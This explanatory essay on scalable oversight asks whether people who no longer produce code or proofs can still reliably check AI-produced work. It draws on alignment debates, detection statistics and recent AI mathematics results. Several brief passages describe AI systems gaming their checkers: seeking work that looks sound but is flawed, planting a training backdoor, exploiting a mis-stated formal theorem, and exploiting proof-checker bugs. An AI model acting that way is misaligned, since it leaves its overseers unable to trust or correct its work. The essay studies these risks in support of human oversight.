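# Can people reliably check work they can no longer produce themselves?

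## The claim that checking is easier than producing

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks where they are more capable than their supervisors. Most of its methods end with a person who looks at a piece of work and decides whether to use it. The quality of that decision depends partly on the method, but also on how far judging a piece of work requires being able to do it. Mathematics, medicine and aviation had to deal with this question long before AI agents existed.

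Suppose an engineer at an AI company has to approve an AI agent's change to the code that trains a model. The engineer wrote such code by hand until about two years ago, and since then has described what the code should do and read what the AI wrote. The tests pass, the code is tidy, and nothing in it looks wrong. Two years ago, the engineer reaching that verdict would have made the usual mistakes in such code, and tracked them down, within the past month. It is not obvious whether losing that recent practice makes the verdict less reliable.

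Generation here means producing a solution, such as a proof, a program, a diagnosis or an answer. Verification means judging whether a given solution is correct and fit for use. People who say that verification is easier than generation may mean any of three things, and they often offer evidence for one as support for another. Usually they mean that it takes less effort. An engineer can read in twenty minutes a code change that would have taken two days to write. They may also mean that someone who could never have written the change, such as a product manager, can still tell whether it is right. Or they may mean that an engineer who once could write it, but has stopped writing code, can judge it as well as before. This third claim is about recent practice, which here means having produced the relevant kind of work oneself within the last weeks or months. Someone can accept the claim about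 effort and reject the other two, because reading code might take a tenth of the time that writing it takes and still be something that only people who write code can do well.

### Why alignment plans lean on it

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, set out the fullest defence of the claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Under his plan, people would build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does most of the research, and evaluate what it produces instead of solving the alignment of very capable AI themselves. The plan reduces people's work only if evaluating the research is easier than doing it.

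Leike collects cases where evaluation seems easier than production. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one, and employers spend far less effort judging their staff than the staff spend working. His best numbers come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, which once had separate committees review the same papers. A paper takes at least a thousand hours to write, by Leike's estimate, and four reviews of it take about twelve hours in all. Even so, the committees made the same accept-or-reject decision 77% of the time.

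That figure needs some care, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree a little over 62% of the time, and two committees can agree and both be wrong. Most of the reviewers also write such papers themselves. The experiment is decent evidence that checking takes less effort than producing, but it doesn't show whether people can still check reliably after they stop producing, because it had no group of reviewers who had given up research, say, two years earlier.

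Leike also lists exceptions. Writing one's signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is that signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. The exception closest to the engineer's situation is code that a reviewer must check without running, because it might contain a trojan. Leike concedes that rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it, which makes rewriting a sensible fallback if the reviewer can still write the program.

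A second AI system can also make checking easier. In the workshop talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a model that writes a whole code base. People are bad at finding all the bugs in one. If a second model identifies the faulty line and an input that triggers the bug, a person can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less knowledgeable judge, relies on something similar. Confirming a particular flaw doesn't show that no others remain, and Leike says the assistant might miss some.

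Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards what they rate highly), takes a similar view. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he traces that work to his belief, held since 2015, that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment involve humans. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he claims that verification is far easier than generation in practically every field of research and development. He presents most of the disagreements in that post without argument, so it is better read as a report of his experience than as a proof.

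By January 2026 Leike thought the automated researcher was close. In *Alignment is not solved* he argues that staff will be able to follow a human-level automated researcher's work because "it’s our domain of expertise after all". He also reports that Anthropic's coding agent was by then writing almost all of the team's research code, which people had mostly written by hand at the start of 2025, and that the model was doing most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their headcount to keep such tools. The staff gained their expertise by doing the work that the model has taken over, and Leike does not discuss whether that expertise will last.

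Some alignment research can be checked externally, meaning that a test, such as running a program, settles whether the work is correct without drawing on the checker's own expertise. Anthropic had AI agents look for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and flattery, and the best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. Safety benchmarks and an automated behavioural audit measured the results, so nobody had to judge by eye whether the method was clever. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most hopeful about work like this, which experiments or formal methods can check, and he distinguishes it from what he calls conceptual alignment research. It matters how much research can't be checked this way, and Leike wrote in April 2026 that most alignment research is "not very crisp and requires research taste when evaluating".

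### The argument from complexity theory

Sudoku is a clear example of the formal version of the claim. Solving one means trying out candidates against many constraints at once. Checking a finished grid only means confirming that each of the nine rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once, which a patient child can do without ever having solved a Sudoku. The gap is far wider for factoring. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1000-digit prime numbers and asking someone else to recover them. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking an answer takes a split second, and the security of the internet depends on this difference.

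Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, defines two relevant classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that some procedure can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has evidence, such as a completed grid, that a procedure can check within the same kind of limit. Everything in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems in NP have no fast method of solution. For those problems, verification would be easier than generation, and Leike puts them first on his list.

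John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this shows less than it seems to. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so people have only noticed that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy.

His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Anyone can do this, since a single line that prints a word is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly check, for every program somebody else might write, whether it halts.

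Several people objected in the comments that no overseer is in that position. An overseer has a single program or plan to check, so they don't need a method that works for every possible program. If they can't tell whether the program halts, they can send it back and ask for one where they can tell. They can also ask for a proof along with the program and reject any proof they can't follow. One commenter thought semiprimes, the products of exactly two primes, were a better example than halting. Making a large one takes a single multiplication, but recognising one means factoring it. The maker could remove that difficulty by handing over the two factors.

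A reply in the same discussion argued that sending back whatever looks doubtful protects an overseer only against work that looks doubtful. A system trying to get its work approved has reason to look for work that seems fine but is flawed, and it will search for gaps in that particular overseer's understanding. Leike had conceded a similar point in 2022, giving the example of a malicious system that plants a backdoor in a model purely by controlling the randomness used in training. An evaluator who does not know this is possible will miss the backdoor when reading the training code.

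A small proof further down the thread bears more on lost practice than the halting example does. For any fixed yes-or-no problem, checking cannot be harder than solving, because a checker can always ignore the evidence and solve the problem from scratch. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves a related result about software tools. It defines an analyser as a tool that takes a program and works out a statement that is true of it, and a verifier as one that takes a program and a proposed statement and answers either "true" or "don't know". Any analyser can be turned into a verifier of equal power by running it and checking whether the statement it finds implies the proposed one. A verifier can be turned into an analyser by trying every possible statement if there are finitely many, but no general method exists if there are infinitely many.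 In that sense, finding is strictly harder than checking. Both proofs that checking is no harder depend on the checker being able to produce an answer itself.

### Easier, or easy

Wentworth returned to the subject in June 2024 with *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to a single belief. On Wentworth's reading, Christiano thinks that verifying solutions is generally easy, and therefore that delegation basically works, including delegating alignment research to AI. Wentworth thinks delegation usually goes wrong, and he uses household products as evidence. If he researched his keyboard or refrigerator in depth, he says, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. In the comments he gives the example of a desk and screen that put his neck at an awkward angle. He doesn't notice the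 angle, and when his neck later hurts, it takes some investigation to find out why.

Christiano did not reply, but others who knew his views did, and they thought Wentworth had misunderstood him. Mark Xu, who worked with Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, wrote that Christiano does not think verification is generally easy and considers it hard in hiring, for example. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself and to some extent for Christiano, pointed out that "verification is easier than generation" and "verification is easy" are completely different claims, and that Wentworth was attacking the second, which they don't hold. A refrigerator's hidden faults are evidence against the first claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

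Shah's point is logically correct. It also shows how little assurance an overseer gets from knowing only that checking is easier than producing. Suppose the engineer reads the code for twenty minutes and catches four in ten of the serious faults, when writing it would have taken two days. Checking the code was far easier than writing it, but the other six in ten serious faults still went into the training run.

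Whether it is acceptable to miss some errors depends on how much harm a missed error does, and much of the disagreement is about this. One commenter on the 2022 post said that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. The commenter added that if missing an error carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would think themselves competent to review. The reply was that nobody would then be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful probability of catching what is wrong. Wentworth argued in 2024 that the whole plan is blocked if people's survival depends on even one property they can't verify, and he suggested that strategic deception might be such a property. Xu answered that deception takes many forms, that people can check for some of them, and that each check provides evidence about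 whether a system is dangerous.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* compares how hard tasks are to check with how hard they are to do. Some are much easier to check, such as a sudoku puzzle or a large website that took a team years to build but that any layperson can see is working. Others take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers or following someone else's data-processing script. Some take longer to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and thorough tests make code much quicker to check.

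His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He describes verifiable tasks as those where people agree on the right answers, solutions can be checked quickly and in bulk, the results of checking closely track quality, and solutions can be ranked. These are all properties of the task rather than the checker, which is reasonable when the checker is a program.

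### Where practice drops out

Complexity theory measures how many steps a procedure takes and assumes that whoever carries it out does so correctly. It therefore applies to a child checking a finished Sudoku grid, but not to an engineer reviewing a change to training code. The engineer has no complete procedure for deciding that the change is right and relies on a trained eye for what tends to go wrong, which may weaken without practice.

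The guarantee that checking is never harder than producing fails for a similar reason. It depends on the checker being able to produce the answer from scratch. People who have lost that ability also lose Leike's fallback of rewriting suspicious code. In the middle of Wei's scale, where checking a script amounts to working through it again, the two abilities would probably decline together, but at the Sudoku end there is no reason to expect checking to decline at all.

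Sending back whatever one can't follow works only if reviewers notice when they have stopped following. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post divided hard-to-verify work into work the reviewer is unsure about and work the reviewer is sure about while overlooking something. Only the second kind is dangerous, and the commenter guessed that it is rare when the reviewer is good. But a reviewer two years out of practice may still find the code familiar and feel no doubt, and may not know about a kind of error that became common after they stopped. If they do notice doubt, they will send back more and more work that is sound, which is a separate problem.

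The everyday examples don't fill the gap either. Spectators and smartphone buyers could never produce what they judge, and they have a scoreboard or a phone to try out. The NeurIPS reviewers are mostly practising researchers. None of the arguments above includes observations of people who used to do the work but no longer can.

People who can no longer produce a kind of work may well still be able to check it. People often understand a language for decades after they have stopped speaking it well, and the ability to spot mistakes may similarly outlast the ability to avoid making them. Complexity theory and Wentworth's refrigerator example don't address this question. Answering it requires measuring how well people check work after they have stopped producing it.

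### How a checker fails, and how to measure it

Suppose the engineer approves a faulty change. One explanation is deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse. In that case, the engineer would have recognised the fault two years earlier but now misses it, even with plenty of time and without seeing anyone else's opinion.

But the engineer may be as able to spot errors as ever, and may have checked less carefully after seeing that an AI agent had written and tested the change. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output or to miss what the machine fails to flag, affects people whatever their skill.

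People may also struggle to check work because they haven't followed how it was done. A programmer in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes a colleague implementing the next step of something the programmer is building. The programmer is "pretty lost" at that point, and even after hearing what the colleague did would probably rather have done the step themselves. The programmer is in full practice and working on their own project, but lacks the context of the last hour's work. The same programmer can review a colleague's finished work fairly well, and much faster than they could have written it, but often can't tell whether it was the right thing to build without knowing the plan for the whole project.

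Deference, losing track of the project and lost skill look alike from outside, because in each case a fault gets through. Telling them apart requires changing the conditions. If the engineer finds the fault once the AI's verdict is hidden, deference was to blame. If a briefing on the project helps instead, the engineer had lost track of it. If neither helps, and a colleague who still writes such code finds the fault under the same conditions, lost skill is the most likely explanation. Regular practice is an obvious remedy for lost skill, but there is much less reason to expect it to cure deference. Airlines and nuclear plants have had to decide whether and how to keep people in practice so that their skill is there when needed.

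Measuring any of this takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that a checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the checker wrongly flags. Psychologists combine them into the sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. In the model behind the formula, every item gives the checker some impression of wrongness. The impressions from sound items form one bell curve, and those from faulty items form a second curve of the same width, centered at a higher value. The distance between the two peaks is d′. The checker flags any item whose impression exceeds some threshold. Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′.

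Suppose one reviewer flags 50% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones, while a second flags 80% of faulty changes and 40% of sound ones. Given 1,000 changes of which 100 are faulty, the first misses 50 faults and the second misses 20. A manager who counts only misses will prefer the second, although a reviewer could avoid all misses by rejecting every change. The second reviewer also rejects 360 sound changes, against 45 for the first. The first reviewer's d′ is z(0.50) − z(0.05) = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645, and the second's is about 1.1, so the second is worse at telling good code from bad and misses fewer faults only because they object more often.

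Misses mislead about decline in the same way. Suppose the first reviewer is tested again after two years, and the hit rate has dropped.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 5% | 1.645 |
| After, readier to approve | 30% | 1.5% | 1.65 |
| After, worse at telling faulty from sound | 30% | 5% | 1.12 |
| After, reads only half the changes and approves the rest | 25% | 2.5% | 1.29 |

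In the second and third rows the reviewer misses the same number of faults, but only in the third has the ability to discriminate declined. In the last row, the reviewer judges the changes they read as well as ever but approves the others unread because they trust the AI. This also lowers their d′, so a fall in d′ does not prove that a reviewer has lost skill. To tell lost skill from misplaced trust, one would also need to know how long the reviewer spent on each change, or how well they do when they aren't told that the work is the AI's.

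## Mathematicians checking proofs

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that had stood for eighty years, and nine outside mathematicians vouched for the disproof. In July a mathematician using an Anthropic model refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, and several people confirmed the refutation within a day. These cases are better evidence for the claim than Leike's examples of sports fans and smartphone buyers, because experts had tried and failed to produce these results. But the two checks were very different and support different versions of the claim.

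### The unit distance proof

The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and specifically that the number never exceeds n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for a fixed ε above zero. In the version that the checkers wrote out, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive ε, however small, refutes the conjecture.

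*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, gives a shortened proof and a personal note from each of them. OpenAI's staff approached Daniel Litt because he knew the relevant algebraic number theory. He had little experience with the problem, but he writes that it did not take him long to convince himself that the disproof was correct. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had never come across the problem, while Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to build a counterexample without success. Timothy Gowers writes that he lacks the background to assess the disproof in detail, so the nine did not each check every line. None of them says how many hours the check took. Victor Wang thinks it went smoothly because the whole argument fits into a few pages that a graduate student in number theory could read. He thinks people might have been less willing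 to spend time on the details of a longer argument.

Although the proof is short, nobody had found it, because its approach looked unpromising. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers, and mathematicians can replace these with the whole numbers of a larger number system. The natural way to do that is to fix one system and take bigger and bigger regions of it. Will Sawin explains that every system then gives essentially the same bound as Erdős's grid, so the calculation gives no reason to think that switching systems will help. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and moved through an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated systems. Tsimerman had considered this approach but was put off because it is hard to keep track of and often fails.

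Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, says that a human discoverer would have had to spend serious time trying to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know class field theory (a branch of number theory) well enough to see that existing results could complete the proof. A checker needed only the knowledge of class field theory. Wood believes that the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves if somebody had assembled them a month earlier and they had spent similar time looking for one. That is easy to say afterwards, and Tsimerman warns against calling a finished proof obvious. But Gowers makes a similar point with a proposed measure of difficulty, roughly the length of the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct a proof. Here the list might begin with "look for a counterexample"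 and "generalise the best known construction", and he suspects that the full list is fairly short.

The checkers had failed to find this proof, but most of them produce mathematics of this kind for a living. Some of them improved the proof while checking it. Sawin noticed that one prime number is enough at a step where the model had used many. The episode is good evidence that checking can take much less effort than finding. It provides very little evidence about how well people could check such a proof if they could never do algebraic number theory, or gave it up some years ago.

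It also tested the checkers only on a correct proof. They accepted it, but so would a checker who accepts everything. Wood points out that the success leaves out all the times an AI claimed a proof and was wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and she does not think mathematicians are ready for that.

### A counterexample anyone can check

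The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use only polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or squashes space around each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map never flattens anything, and nearby inputs always have different outputs. The conjecture held that in this case no two inputs share an output, however far apart they are, and that another polynomial map undoes the first.

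Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on 20 July 2026, in what Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes as a very casual post on X. He had found it with the model Claude Fable. It is a map from three numbers to three numbers:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy),  y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy),  2x − 3x²y − x³z )

A reader who remembers some school algebra can do half of the check. At (0, 0, −1/4), almost every term vanishes and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), 1 + xy is −1/2, so the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Two different inputs have the same output, so the map has no inverse. The other half is confirming that the determinant equals −2 everywhere, which is tedious by hand but immediate on a computer.

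Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short piece of Mathematica code that does the whole check of the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it in Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. Their entry is dated the day of the announcement, and they report that other people had posted independent checks that same day. Terence Tao called it "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted on his blog What's new a day later.

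Finding the map is much harder than checking it. For polynomials of this degree, Tao counts 1,299 coefficients of the determinant that all have to vanish, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to hit on such a map by luck. He tried to re-derive the example with as few apparent miracles as possible, and was left with one for which he has no satisfactory geometric explanation. So Tao can be certain that the counterexample works without fully understanding why. The check is a calculation with a definite end, and being an active researcher in algebraic geometry does not make it more reliable. This supports the second version of the claim, that people can tell whether a piece of work is right even if they could never have produced it.

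### When experts read carefully and still fail

A proof of the Jacobian conjecture would have no easy test, unlike a counterexample. In 2004 Carolyn Dean of the University of Michigan believed she had proved the conjecture for maps of two variables, a case that is still open. Mel Hochster, an expert in the field, announced a series of talks on the proof in a message that Agol (2004) forwarded as *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*. He mentioned at least five published proofs that had turned out to be wrong. He had spent about a hundred hours since mid-August going over every detail of Dean's proof, and he concluded, "It is correct." Dean then found a hole in the proof, as Peter Woit recorded in an update to his blog post *Proof of the Jacobian Conjecture*.

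It is hard to think of a better-qualified checker than Hochster. He was working in the field, had reason to be suspicious and took his time, so neither lost practice nor haste explains why he missed the error. The author, who had built the argument, caught it. This is only one case, and there are others on the other side. According to the magazine Plus, a team of reviewers found a gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to about a hundred pages, and Wiles took another year to repair it. Being in practice evidently allows a mathematician to find such gaps but doesn't guarantee it.

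Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the one grocers use for oranges, which fills about 74%. Hales's proof consisted of some 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After several years, the head of the panel reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it, and an editor told Hales that they had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005 anyway.

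Nobody suggested that the referees lacked the skill. Checking a proof is supposed to take less effort than producing one, but here it wore out a dozen specialists and left them less certain than mathematicians normally require. Wang's remark about the unit distance proof fits this rather well. How much effort checking saves depends a good deal on the length of the proof, and there is no particular reason for AI systems to keep proofs short.

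### Experiments on judging proofs

Researchers in mathematics education have studied this kind of checking, which they call proof validation, under more controlled conditions. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), Annie and John Selden interviewed eight undergraduates at the start of an introductory course on writing proofs. Each read four arguments by other students for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. The undergraduates were right in 46% of their first judgements and, after going back over the arguments, in 81% of their judgements at the end of the interview.

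The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because only one of the four arguments was a proof and a student who rejected all four would have scored 75%. A single accuracy figure can hide this kind of bias, and eight students and one theorem are too few to compute a useful d′. Still, the students did not become better at writing proofs in an hour, so they must have been able to see much of what they missed at first. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, cites the study as evidence that students judge whether something is a proof by surface features such as format and symbols. If so, they would tend to accept a good-looking argument whatever its logic, which matters when the author is a language model.

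Keith Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, watched eight mathematicians do the same sort of task. When a step was not obvious to them, they sometimes tried it on examples, argued informally that it had to be true, or constructed a proof of it. Checking a proof therefore involves some proving. Written proofs leave out whatever the author expects the reader to fill in, and a reader who can't do so has to trust the author or send the proof back.

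Even so, active mathematicians agree less than one might expect about whether a proof is valid. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013) showed 109 research-active mathematicians a short argument from undergraduate calculus and asked whether it was a valid proof. Roughly a quarter said it was and the rest said it was not, so two of them picked at random would have agreed only about six times in ten. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. Those who accepted it mostly kept their answer after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised, which suggests that they had a different standard for what a proof may leave out, rather than that they had overlooked something. An overseer who is told that a mathematician has checked a proof may therefore not know which standard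 the mathematician applied.

None of these studies compares people who can produce proofs with people who used to be able to. The closest test with an ordinary class would be to have the same students write some proofs and check others, and see whether the better writers are also the better checkers. They probably would be. But both scores rise with mathematical knowledge and care, so even a strong correlation would be compatible with writing having no effect on checking. The students would also hardly differ in recent practice, since they would all have been writing proofs for the class. Isolating the effect of recent practice would take a different group, such as mathematicians who left research to become administrators, alongside colleagues with the same training and a similar record who continued. Both groups would check a mix of sound proofs and verified proofs in which the experimenter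 had planted errors. If the administrators had a lower d′ even with unlimited time, that would be real evidence that the ability to check proofs has to be maintained through practice.

### What a formal proof checker found

Besides relying on referees, Hales started a project to write out his proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The project finished in 2014. To use a formal proof checker such as Isabelle or Lean, the author must write the theorem and the proof in a programming language in which every definition is exact. A small core program, called the kernel, then confirms that each step follows from the axioms and what has already been proved. This check is fully external, and fatigue doesn't affect it on long proofs.

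Doing this by hand took Hales's project more than a decade, but AI has made it fast. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude wrote a formal proof of the theorem in about eleven days, leaving no step unproved and using only Lean's three standard axioms. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes as the longest proof people have ever written.

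A group is, roughly, the collection of symmetries of some object, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof over several decades, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's engineers and mathematicians, turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

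While formalising the proof, they found mistakes that the referees of those articles had missed. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, wrong table entries and unstated conditions, but Axiom calls 34 departures from the published record noteworthy. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result needed to show that the list is complete. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the 1986 proof depends on a false assertion and that the formalisation produced counterexamples to it. The theorem is true, but Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to prove it another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

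For forty years, a proof at the centre of the field contained a false step, and specialists relied on it. This can be read as evidence against human checking or in its favour. There were 34 noteworthy problems in 15,000 pages, about one in every 440 pages, and the classification survived all of them. The referees and later readers were evidently much better at telling whether a result was true than whether every line of its proof was correct. Experienced mathematicians have a feeling for which statements are likely to hold, which may come from years of working with the objects. That feeling is less helpful for checking an AI's proof of something nobody has a feeling for yet.

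Another formalisation project, *FormaTheoria* (2026), found similar slips in the standard literature of group theory. For example, Huppert's textbook misstates a theorem of Dickson's by requiring a number t to divide both (pᵐ − 1)/d and pᶠ − 1, when it should divide pᵐ − 1 and (pᶠ − 1)/d. A specialist who already knows the theorem may well miss the misplaced d, or correct it without noticing.

Familiarity can also hide larger gaps. Scott Kominers of Harvard had taught a 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann dozens of times and built on it in his own research. According to *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), Axiom's system then flagged an assumption in the theorem's foundations that Aumann had stated but never proved. Some of the colleagues Kominers called said that the assumption made sense and that Aumann knew about it. Even if he did, generations of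 students had presumably read the proof without being told.

### What is left for people to check

Once the kernel has accepted a proof, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard, who writes the blog Xena, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Somebody might write this in Lean as a statement about all natural numbers a, b and c. That version is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

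That mistake is harmless in practice, because the kernel will never accept a proof of the resulting statement. The dangerous mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. The company Harmonic credited its AI system, Aristotle, with solving several of Erdős's open problems. The mathematician John Baez noted that for one of them, number 480, Aristotle had found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal statement. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, but the statement it proved was not Erdős's problem.

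The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines, and somebody who could never follow a page of the proof can learn to read them. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. Buzzard reports that the file containing Axiom's statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code in a library that AI wrote. About 5,600 of those lines matter, since they define the groups on the list, including sporadic groups that no human-checked library contains yet. He has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

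He thinks by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a faulty definition had left off one of the real groups, the statement would be false and no proof would exist. But a definition that let too much onto the list would not prevent a proof, because the theorem would then be weaker than the real one and, if anything, easier to prove.

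The person checking a proof also has to establish that the code states the paper's main theorem. When OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers in the autumn of 2026, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and Buzzard found that for around 38 of these the code does not state the main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with verified code could easily have assumed it did. That mistake concerns which result the code covers, and avoiding it requires no mathematics.

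Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, can also have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows Lean accepting a bogus proof of the theorem a few lines long. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Nobody thinks such bugs are common, but a system optimized to get proofs accepted might find one before people do. Checking important proofs with a second program written by different people is an easy precaution.

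### Does delegating the work use up the checkers?

When AI writes the proofs, people mainly need to be good at judging them. Osano, who teaches mathematics at the University of Cape Town, argues that this arrangement may undermine itself, a problem he calls the verification instability. He distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. A bounded check involves substituting the answer into the problem to see whether it fits, as with the Jacobian counterexample. In an unbounded check, no such substitution is possible. Deciding whether a proof step is valid or merely plausible, or whether a model suits the situation, takes "essentially the competence needed to have done the work", and often more. People acquire that competence by doing the work, so students who hand it to AI before they have acquired the competence will be unable to do the checking left to them.

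This is a worry about never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training. The argument does not directly cover how long an engineer or mathematician who already has the skill stays reliable after they stop using it.

The distinction fits the cases well. Checking the Jacobian counterexample took some arithmetic, while an expert spent a hundred hours reading Dean's proof and still got it wrong. Osano's own example fits less well. A student asks an AI for the eigenvectors of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are the directions that the matrix only stretches. The AI wrongly answers that the matrix stretches the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 3. To check this, the student multiplies the matrix by (1, −1) and gets (1, −1) back, so the factor is 1. Osano says that a student who could not have found the eigenvectors cannot run this check. But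 finding them requires solving an equation for the possible factors, whereas the check takes four multiplications and two additions. By his own account of bounded checks, a student who couldn't have produced the answer should be able to confirm or reject it. The student does have to know what an eigenvector is, but that is much easier than finding one.

His second example is stronger. A lake holds a stock of fish that grows quickly when it is of middling size and slowly when it is close to what the lake can support. Asked for a sustainable catch, the AI gives the largest constant catch that the equations allow, rK/4, where r is the growth rate and K is the most fish that the lake can support. The algebra is correct, but at that catch one bad year or a slight overestimate of r sends the stock towards collapse. Substituting the answer back into the equations does not reveal this. Osano's claim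 that only a student who has worked through the equations will see it seems too strong, since a fisheries officer who has watched a stock collapse might distrust the figure without being able to solve the equations. But the example does show that the checker needs some knowledge that the answer does not supply, and working through such problems is the usual way to get it.

Formal proof checkers also change the argument more than he allows. He counts checking the validity of a proof step as unbounded, which is right for a proof written on paper. When the step is written in Lean, the kernel checks it, and AI systems now write the Lean. That removes much of the work that Hochster and Hales's referees had to do. People still choose the definitions and the model.

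There is little evidence that delegation harms the ability to check. Osano relies mainly on a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand secondary school students. Students with unrestricted use of a GPT-4 tutor did better in practice sessions than students who never had it, but worse in a later exam taken without it. A version of the tutor that gave hints but withheld answers did not harm exam results. This is good evidence that students learn less when a machine gives them solutions, but the exam tested whether they could solve problems, not whether they could find mistakes in someone else's solutions. The experiment is evidence of harm to checking only if the two abilities go together, which is the point in dispute.

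Osano's paper contains no data, and he calls the idea that students must construct before they delegate a bet on an open question. He would let students hand over a type of work once they have shown that they can catch errors in it. This rule would directly test that ability, whatever it turns out to depend on. It would also guard against another problem he raises, that people's confidence that they have understood technical material is only weakly related to whether they have.

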